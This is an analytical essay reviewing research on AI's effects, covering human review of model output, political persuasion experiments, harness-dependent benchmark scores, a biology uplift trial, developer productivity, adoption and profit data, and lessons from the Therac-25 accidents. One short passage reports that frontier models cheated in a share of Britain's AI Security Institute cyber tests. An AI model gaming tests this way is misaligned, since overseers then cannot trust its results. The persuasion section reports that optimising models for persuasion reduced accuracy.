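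Many rules for AI rely on a person who checks the model's output and can overrule it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested how much such a person adds when the model is the better judge. More than 420 people and the model GPT-5-mini answered questions on specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and lie detection. The model beat the people by about 19 percentage points on average. The best way of combining them, which used confidence to choose between their answers, reached 69.3 per cent, only 0.4 points above the model alone. Two methods of helping people with the model's suggestions each added 0.2 points when used in the same kind of combination. One of these methods made people more accurate when the model was right but did not meaningfully help them when it was wrong, which is when a checker is needed.

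People can also trust a model too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether statements were lies, using a model's predictions and information on its accuracy and confidence. Participants given an accurate model were right 76 per cent of the time, although the model alone was right 90 per cent of the time. People were reluctant to accept a confident accusation. Participants given a poor model were right 57 per cent of the time, which was not a significant improvement on the model.

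This second experiment changes both layers, so it can detect an interaction between them. Human judgement made little difference to the poor model's accuracy and lowered the accurate model's by 14 points. The better model still raised participants' accuracy by 19 points, but this was less than the gap between the two models on their own. The study cites a compatible earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that combining people and AI tends to help in tasks where people are the better judges and to hurt where AI is.

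Neither experiment tested trained professionals with a real duty to check the model's answers. An organisation might choose reviewers who know the subject, give them evidence that the model lacks, or reward them for catching errors. Still, the results count against the idea that adding a human reviewer after the model is enough to make an institution safer. Reviewers let too many errors through in one experiment and rejected correct answers in the other, so the same instruction to reviewers could improve one system and damage the other.

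### Different models, the same kind of user

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on the technical side. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in Britain each talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a fixed position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. The researchers drew all participants from the same pool and assigned the conditions at random, so differences in persuasion reflect the models and their instructions.

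Larger models were more persuasive, with a gain of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable product, could matter more. In a direct comparison, OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, though the two are thought to be the same size.

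The researchers also did their own post-training. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least twelve replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This raised the persuasive effect of two open Llama models by 2.3 points on average. The smaller one, which can run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9 and became roughly as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the Llama models to imitate earlier successful conversations had no measurable effect.

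Telling the model about the person it was talking to, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. An instruction to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Its effect also depended on the model, since the most persuasive models had their largest advantage over the older GPT-4o when told to use facts and evidence.

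More persuasion usually came with less accuracy. When the later GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. A model that makes many claims in a few minutes apparently gets more of them wrong, and the number of claims persuades people.

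Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the persuasive power of AI in the near future will come more from post-training and instructions than from size. Lewontin's point applies here, because the conclusion depends on which models are compared. It rests on comparing a single post-training gain of 3.5 points with predicted gains of 1.6 or 3.2 points from using 10 or 100 times more computation than today's largest models. But the largest model in the experiment was more than 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and the predicted difference over that range is more than 6 points. By these estimates, size matters more than post-training across all the models tested, but less among the most advanced ones.

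The small Llama model may be the most important result for institutions. A law that applies only to models above some amount of training computation would not cover it, and anyone with the published weights and enough conversations could repeat the procedure. This supports the technical-limits claim in one respect, because a property of the technology makes one kind of rule ineffective. But any campaign office could write the instruction to use information. Its effect shows that a user's choice can change a model's effect about as much as a good deal of engineering can.

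The experiment also held constant how people came to talk to a persuading model, which may matter a great deal outside it. Participants were paid, and their conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with a machine, and they call this a critical bottleneck. An advertiser, a party or a social network that found a way to start such conversations could change the total effect more than any of the training methods did. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the effect sizes are probably out of date, and the ranking of methods may be too.

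Models also differ in how often they break rules when the task stays the same. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in cyber tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, its GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent.

### The software around the model

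The software between a model's weights and the user, which engineers call a harness, can change a result as much as a new model does. It determines which tools the model can use, what information carries over from one request to the next and how the program manages the text the model receives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses. The benchmark places models in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules they have to work out by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent, at a cost of $26,000, with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. With a harness that preserves the model's own reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it scored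 99.9 per cent for $19,000.

The same two features had helped an earlier model. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the benchmark's public tasks with the official harness and 38.3 per cent with both features switched on. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. The company has an interest in the higher figures, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published both of Astra's scores.

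The Next Web's headline attributes Astra's near-perfect score to the harness and not the model. Lewontin thought this kind of division absurd. If one man mixes mortar while another lays the bricks, he wrote, we can't compare their contributions to the wall by measuring the volume of each material. A harness can't score anything without a model, and Sol reached only 38.3 per cent with similar harness features. The results support a narrower claim, that changing the harness raised Astra's score on these tasks by 37 points. ARC Prize tested Astra on tasks that are not public, so its scores and Sol's cannot be combined into a proper comparison of two models under two harnesses.

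Since harnesses are technical, the result does not favour institutions over technology. It does make capability harder to treat as a property of the model, because it is hard to say whether Astra's capability on this benchmark is 62.7 or 99.9 per cent. A regulator who tested the model with minimal software could seriously underestimate what a customer can do with it. A hospital could overestimate the model's capability if it relied on the higher score but installed the model with poorer software.

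### From test questions to laboratory benches and code

Models now do well in written tests of biology, which raises the fear that they could help amateurs make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for four hours each weekday without technical guidance.

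Participants had five tasks, which together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a type widely used in gene therapy. The organisers described only the goals, so participants had to find a method and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

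Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). More of the AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent compared with 55.3 per cent), although chance could explain the difference. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

So few people completed the tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An analysis they added afterwards that pooled the tasks estimates that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large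 effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The models scored well on tests but helped little in the trial, partly because they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials in the DNA task, and partly because a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Heavy users of AI did no better at growing cells than light users. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped. The trial can't separate the effect of the models' errors from that of the users' inexperience, since it didn't give the same models to trained biologists.

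The result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that the laboratory work is the hard part of making a biological weapon, at least for the models available that summer. These included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Opus 4, with GPT-5 added for the last weeks, all without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The result may not hold for newer models, and Hong and colleagues advise against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case. A model that made fewer errors in DNA sequences would remove one obstacle, but it would not necessarily improve a beginner's manual skill.

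A study of experienced programmers and its follow-up allow some comparison over time. In the first half of 2025, METR asked 16 developers to bring a total of 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to save time, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

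METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new ones 4 per cent less. Both intervals include zero, running from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the returning developers and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones.

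METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because the group of developers had changed along with the tools. More developers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks and AI halves the time for only three of them. She saves an hour and a half, or 15 per cent. If she withholds those three tasks, the trial will measure no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on any one task.

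A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this explanation. It estimates a speed-up of 6 per cent overall, but 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the tasks developers withheld were more extreme cases of the same kind, the true average is higher. The largest estimate for any one developer was 25 per cent, though the highest of many individual estimates may be partly due to chance.

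The finding of a slowdown is therefore out of date, but METR's update calls the new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) goes a little further, saying that the data suggest a material acceleration from more recent models. Even a firm estimate could not attribute the change to the models alone, because the tools around them had also improved and the developers had gained practice and reorganised their work. Company data can include people who refuse to work without AI, but usually lack randomisation.

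### The institutions that no experiment has varied

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues proposed in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) that researchers evaluate AI at three levels. For misinformation, a capability test measures how often a model states falsehoods. A human interaction test measures whether people believe them, which depends on who is reading and how the application labels its output. A systemic impact test measures effects on public knowledge, which depend on factors such as trusted fact-checking institutions. The levels are not ranked by importance, and researchers can work on all three at once.

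Weidinger and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023. Most tested capability, and few tested human interaction or systemic impact. Experiments such as the persuasion study and the biology trial have since added a good deal of evidence on human interaction. For systemic impact, no experiment appears to have randomly assigned a law, a regulator or a whole organisation's way of working with AI.

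The reason is mostly practical, since a liability law applies to a whole country from a given date and researchers can't randomly assign countries to adopt it. The experiments described here held the law fixed without trying to. All the participants in the persuasion study lived in Britain, and everyone in the biology trial worked in one laboratory under the same safety rules, so neither study could show what a different law would do. People who study laws have to compare places or periods and investigate what went wrong, where many things differ at once.

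Smaller institutions are easier to vary. A hospital group could randomly give half its wards a stronger model for drafting discharge letters, and independently require a second reader in a random half. By comparing the four combinations, it could measure the effect of the model, the effect of the second reader, and whether the reader mattered more or less when the model improved. It would have to assign whole wards, since doctors who share a ward would copy one another's habits, and it would need many wards to detect rare errors. The trial could not measure the effect of the insurer, the regulator or the court, which would be the same for every ward.

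## Field data on AI adoption, productivity and profits

Evidence on how AI affects a whole economy comes from company records, surveys and sales. Supporters of the institutional claim point to how slowly AI has changed everyday work. Narayanan and Kapoor develop this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades.

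### Four stages at different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to economic effects into four stages. Invention produces a method, such as the language model. Innovation turns it into a product. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use the product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which can require firms to reorganise and laws and norms to change. Researchers may improve a method within months, but a firm that has to retrain its staff and redesign its work needs much longer.

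Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical case is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power to the machines. Owners who replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else gained little. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing hiring and training. According to the economic historian Paul David, whose account they follow, electricity's effects did not appear in productivity statistics until nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station.

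The case is a good example of an interaction, because a motor's value depended on the factory around it. But the delay was also partly technical, since power became cheaper and motors improved during those forty years.

A medical example in the essay has the same ambiguity. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, offered a tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor think such errors help explain why most tools for high-stakes predictions about people, such as the risk of a crime, still use decades-old statistical methods. This caution slows adoption, but it stems from a technical property of the models, because errors are harder to find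 in a complicated model than in a simple one.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in a June 2026 essay on software engineers, summarised by Willison (2026). They argue that the main constraints are deciding what to build, checking and answering for the result, and understanding the code and the business well enough to do both, and that writing code was never one of them. They reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once its capabilities pass some threshold. In March 2025, New York added a box about AI to the notices that employers file before large layoffs, and none of the more than 160 companies that filed in the first year ticked it. This is weak evidence against AI-driven layoffs, because employers fill in the form themselves and may not want the publicity.

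Their thesis is about speed and control, though it is easily mistaken for a claim that AI will matter little. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they concede that the word "normal" may have misled readers and that the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology". In August 2026 Narayanan wrote, with Akash Kapur, that he expected AI to create "unfathomably large" value.

### From written code to software that people use

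A few years of data cannot refute a forecast about decades. But if the stages of work done by people limit AI's effects, those effects should shrink between the task AI speeds up and the finished product. Software is a good place to check this because programmers leave detailed records. They save their work in small bundles called commits, submit larger changes for review as pull requests, and publish finished versions as releases.

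Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier who never did. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work on a task alone. The table adds up the effects of all three, measured 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

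| Output | Level relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. The release figure excludes agents that work alone, because they cannot publish software themselves. It also covers only the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption.

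Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by "weak links", meaning that each stage combines work from the previous stage with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. They also give the incoming work a weight of 0.75. If w is the incoming work, h is human effort and both equal 1 before AI, a standard production function with these values gives the output of a stage as:

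(0.75 × w⁻³ + 0.25 × h⁻³)^(−1/3)

If incoming work (w) doubles and human effort (h) stays the same, output rises by 43 per cent. Even unlimited incoming work would raise output by only 59 per cent, and the same loss recurs at the next stage. To raise output further, the firm needs more human effort or a tool that takes over the human part.

Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, and they fitted it only to autocomplete. Agents that work alongside the developer increased files, commits and pull requests by much more than the model predicts, presumably because they also do some of the later work. Better AI can therefore remove some of the human bottlenecks. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood quotes Demirer as saying that some bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that people have to complete because AI isn't good at them. Those delays come from the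 limits of AI, so counting them as institutional would be misleading.

The gains shrink again when software reaches the public. About 100,000 new iPhone and iPad apps were released in April 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024. Yet each month's new apps together still received about the same number of ratings in their first three months, a rough measure of use. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79 to 86 per cent. Many of the new apps may be poor, or good ones may be harder to find. People also have limited time for apps, so even much better software might not increase total use.

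### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company for 28 months. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits, so the paper treats the company's results as an upper bound on what a typical firm could expect.

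He and colleagues studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Their main estimate is that AI itself raised the number by 46 per cent, based on comparing developers with their earlier selves and with colleagues in the same month. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI give average increases of 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

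The announcement itself changed little. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they began using AI and kept rising with use, so the company took ten months to reach its target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers do not seem to have inflated their output by splitting work into smaller pieces.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People also commented on fewer pull requests. The company had reorganised part of its work, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it did so within months. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some reassurance about quality, although this measure misses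 security flaws and code that is hard to maintain.

The gains also depended on the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects begun since 2022 and by 12 per cent in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the reason. Teams with the same model and manager could still get very different results if they worked on different projects.

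### Adoption and profits in the wider economy

Most firms use AI far less than this company. The share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in early November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the Census Bureau's regular business survey. Much of the increase is recent, since the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17 to 20 per cent for December to early May. If the share kept rising at its average pace from November to October, about eight percentage points a year, 70 per cent of firms would be using AI in less than six years. That would be fast compared with electricity, though adoption rarely follows a straight line.

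AI adoption is higher among large firms. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) used the bureau's 22 October release to calculate a recent average of 40.7 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the bureau changed its question that month from AI use in "producing goods or services" to AI use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

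Estimates of adoption also depend on who is surveyed and what counts as "use". *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI, or 32 per cent when firms were weighted by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 per cent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 business owners who had attended its small-business programme. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86 per cent used AI, but only 18 per cent of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations.

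These differences support the distinction between adoption and diffusion, since a firm can truthfully report using AI even if its work has hardly changed. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI was in use at 69 per cent of their firms, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

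*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey carried out in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling up its use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among those at smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22 per cent. Eighty per cent of all respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025.

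Profit gains could have grown without changing the 37 per cent, because a firm counts once whether AI adds a little to its profit or a lot. However, the share of respondents reporting a significant effect of at least 5 per cent of profit also stayed flat, at about 6 per cent. More seriously, profits can stay the same while productivity improves. If AI cuts costs equally for every firm in a market, competition may force them to lower their prices, which passes the gain to their customers.

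Tinkoff and colleagues report that the most successful 6 per cent redesign their work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines. This resembles what happened with electrified factories, but it is weak evidence that redesign causes success. Firms that were already well managed may be better at both redesigning work and making money. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells advice on how to reorganise.

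### Spending that rose with new models

Optimists, however, point to AI companies' accelerating revenue and to Anthropic's first profitable quarter, as Narayanan and Kapur note in *Up the Stack*. The company that He and colleagues studied illustrates where such revenue comes from. Its monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. The share of its pull requests labelled as AI-authored rose to about 90 per cent, most steeply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. Claude Code's share of all public commits on GitHub rose from zero to more than 5 per cent in about a year.

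Customers' management, contracts and legal duties can hardly have changed that much so quickly. Someone who thinks technical properties matter more can therefore argue that better models caused the rise, and that institutions seemed to be the obstacle only until the models were good enough.

Demirer and colleagues provide the best support for this. They followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, so the group stayed the same while the models changed. The effect on commits was stable under two earlier versions of Opus and then rose sharply with Opus 4.5. The effect did not rise this way among people who adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model did not change. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the later gains came mainly from better models and not from practice. But accepting suggested code probably takes less learning than directing an agent,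 and the software around the model was also changing.

He and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion from similar data. At their company, the gains grew as developers gained experience, and each new model came out while use was already rising. They also tested for the effect of an imaginary release in August 2025, when no new model came out. It appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases, so they could not separate the effect of better models from that of everything else that changed over time.

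Firms' plans also predicted adoption quite well. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent of businesses expected to use AI within six months, according to a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper reported by TechInformed. The actual share in the second quarter of 2026 was just over 21 per cent. If unexpected advances in the models had driven most decisions to adopt AI, those forecasts should have been too low.

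Spending on AI also doesn't measure its benefit. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI spending per developer rose about twentyfold while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times, so the AI cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. "Up the Stack" mentions wasteful practices such as leaderboards that rewarded employees for using more AI.

Whether institutions or technical properties seem to matter more depends on whether the comparison is between firms or over time. In any given month, most firms can buy the same leading models, so differences among firms have to come largely from their staff, data and routines. Over a year, the models change a lot and most firms' routines change little, so improvements seem to come from the models. The two invented hospital studies disagreed for the same reason. Separating the causes would require firms that changed only their models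 or only their routines, and competition gives a firm little reason to reorganise but keep an old model.

### Why model companies want to sell applications

Narayanan and Kapur think that AI companies cannot earn lasting profits by selling access to models alone. They start from the Bertrand paradox, an economic argument that firms selling identical products will undercut one another until the price equals the cost of making one more unit. The leading models perform similarly and customers can switch between them easily, so the price of a token (the fragment of text by which AI companies usually charge) should eventually fall close to the cost of producing it.

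They estimate that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recovering $4 trillion over five years would require $800 billion of profit a year, or $16 trillion of annual revenue at a 5 per cent margin. Recovering $8 trillion would require $32 trillion of annual revenue, about a quarter of the world's present economic output.

This calculation probably exaggerates the problem. Narayanan and Kapur use a net margin, which is ordinarily calculated after subtracting depreciation, the yearly charge for the cost of equipment. A company that depreciates its data centres fully over five years and breaks even has therefore already recovered their cost from its customers. If equipment made up half of all costs, a proportion invented for illustration, annual revenue of about $1.7 trillion to $3.4 trillion would pay for the equipment and leave a 5 per cent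 margin. That is still an enormous sum, and if prices did fall to the cost of producing one more token, they would not cover the cost of training the model.

The argument has some historical support. In the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and investors lost roughly $2 trillion. Narayanan and Kapur found the same pattern of thin margins in railways, electricity and airlines, with cloud computing and the chip maker TSMC as partial exceptions. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar attributes the low returns in railways, electricity and telecommunications mainly to regulation. If he is right, those industries are weaker evidence about AI.

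Profits are also a poor guide to how much a layer matters for outcomes. Competition or regulators could keep electricity so cheap that power companies earned little from it, even though factories could not run without it.

Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to avoid low prices by moving up the stack. Customers can easily replace a model, but not a product that holds years of their documents, habits and custom settings. The companies' plans include agents that work as "digital employees", such as Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026. If these agents learned how every team worked, replacing them could become very difficult.

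### ChatGPT, Claude Code and Sharma's prediction

Two of the best-known AI products are successful moves up the stack, although Sharma's generalisation implies that such moves will usually fail. OpenAI has long earned more from ChatGPT than from selling direct access to its models. Developers at the firm that He and colleagues studied had used Cursor, a code editor from a separate application company, but Claude Code soon overtook it and the firm withdrew Cursor in February 2026.

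These two successes are evidence against the generalisation, but they were chosen after their outcomes were known, so they are as poor a sample as Sharma's failures. OpenAI's GPT Store, a marketplace for customised chatbots, was also a move up the stack, and Narayanan and Kapur list it as unsuccessful.

Claude Code is weaker evidence than ChatGPT against Sharma's explanation that companies don't understand users in the layer above, because Anthropic employs many programmers and could learn what they want by watching its own staff. In July 2024, in a passage that Willison quotes, Narayanan complained that OpenAI and Anthropic had concentrated on models without worrying about products. He thought the generality of language models had let developers "fool themselves" into believing that they did not need to find out what customers wanted. That belief is close to the stack fallacy. OpenAI took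 six months to release an iPhone app for ChatGPT, but people used ChatGPT anyway, which suggests that a sufficiently new capability can make up for much neglect of the layer above.

AI companies' next moves will test the mechanism better, because they require knowledge of work these companies do not do themselves. Narayanan and Kapur describe plans to charge for results, such as a fee for each customer complaint resolved. To set such a fee, the seller must know what counts as a resolved complaint and how staff might manipulate the count. Established software companies have spent decades placing teams with their customers to learn such things, and they already hold much of the data. AI companies are sending engineers to work inside customers' firms and forming partnerships with consultancies to acquire the understanding of a market that Sharma thought was very hard to buy.

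Their customers are moving down the stack, the direction Sharma considered easier. In the McKinsey survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. A hospital that has used scheduling software for years knows what it needs from a replacement, and coding agents now supply some of the technical skill it lacked. Companies that sell applications may lose business this way, including AI companies that move up the stack to escape low prices for their models.

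## Investigations of accidents and AI incidents

Adoption and profit figures contain little information about harm. Accident investigations can provide some, because investigators reconstruct what each part of a system did and can ask whether the harm would still have happened if that part had worked.

### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, some of whom died. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the machine. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, government files and letters.

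The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. In March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. Part of the software missed corrections made during the roughly eight seconds the machine took to set its magnets. This left some settings for X-rays and others for electrons, and the software did not check for the mismatch.

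The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose far below the prescribed one. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed the key to continue. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He was supposed to receive 180 rads but received perhaps 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. In April the same fault gave another man at the hospital a fatal overdose.

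An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had the same software fault. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class started, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, he traced the blown fuses to the same fault, which the students triggered by editing the settings in unusual ways. The Therac-20 had independent circuits that kept the beam from turning on, so Leveson and Turner call the fault "just a nuisance" on that machine. AECL had decided not to duplicate all of these hardware protections, known as interlocks, in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

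The two machines differed in other ways too, but accidents rarely allow a comparison this close to an experiment. Either correct software or a working interlock would have prevented the Tyler deaths. Since the deaths required both failures, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of them the software caused.

An interlock was the more useful of the two remedies, because it can stop an overdose caused by a fault that nobody has found yet. In January 1987 a different software fault caused another overdose, in Yakima, Washington. Repairing the Tyler fault could not have prevented it. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe and, as Leveson and Turner recount, asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop routine treatment until the machine had hardware protection.

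Both technology and institutions mattered in this case. An interlock is a piece of hardware, so one technical part would have compensated for another. AECL, as the institution, decided which parts the machine had and how quickly to respond when patients were hurt.

AECL responded badly to accidents with its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. Its 1983 safety analysis had left out software errors, yet put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a small switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It then told customers that its modifications had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. A physicist in Yakima later wrote that this claim was one reason the staff there did not suspect the machine when a patient developed strange burns. In February 1986, AECL wrote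 to them that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

Canadian radiation officials had asked AECL for additional hardware interlocks in November 1985, four months before the first Tyler accident. If the company had installed suitable ones promptly, the two men in Tyler would probably have survived, even with the faulty software.

The evidence about AECL itself is incomplete. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official body investigated the accidents, and she and Turner had to infer much about the company's management from letters and testimony. Their account of the fault and the interlocks is better supported, since physicists at several hospitals tested these themselves.

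### Patterns across other disasters

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026), Kroll, Smart and colleagues set out six lessons from the Therac-25 accidents and other disasters that they think AI developers have not learned. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's accuracy. The researchers argue that organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, work in a permanent rush and discourage bad news. They say organisations also assume that safe components make a safe system, and leave operators to take the blame for decisions made higher up.

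Silicon Valley Bank is one of their examples of an institution discouraging bad news. Its risk staff found in an internal test that rising interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later. Their example of misplaced blame is the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in 2018. The driving system had failed to recognise her, but prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch a machine that usually needed no help.

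Kroll and colleagues do not think a company can solve these problems by appointing an official critic. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly that cold weather made a launch more dangerous, and managers launched anyway. A critic needs information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. It also helps if the organisation agrees in advance which concerns will stop the work.

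The disasters behind these lessons were chosen after the fact, as were Sharma's business failures. Engineers in large organisations raise many warnings, so an investigator who starts from an explosion will find the one that came true. The same disaster can also be used to support many different lessons. Chernobyl appears under three of the six: rushed work, safe components in an unsafe system, and blame placed on operators.

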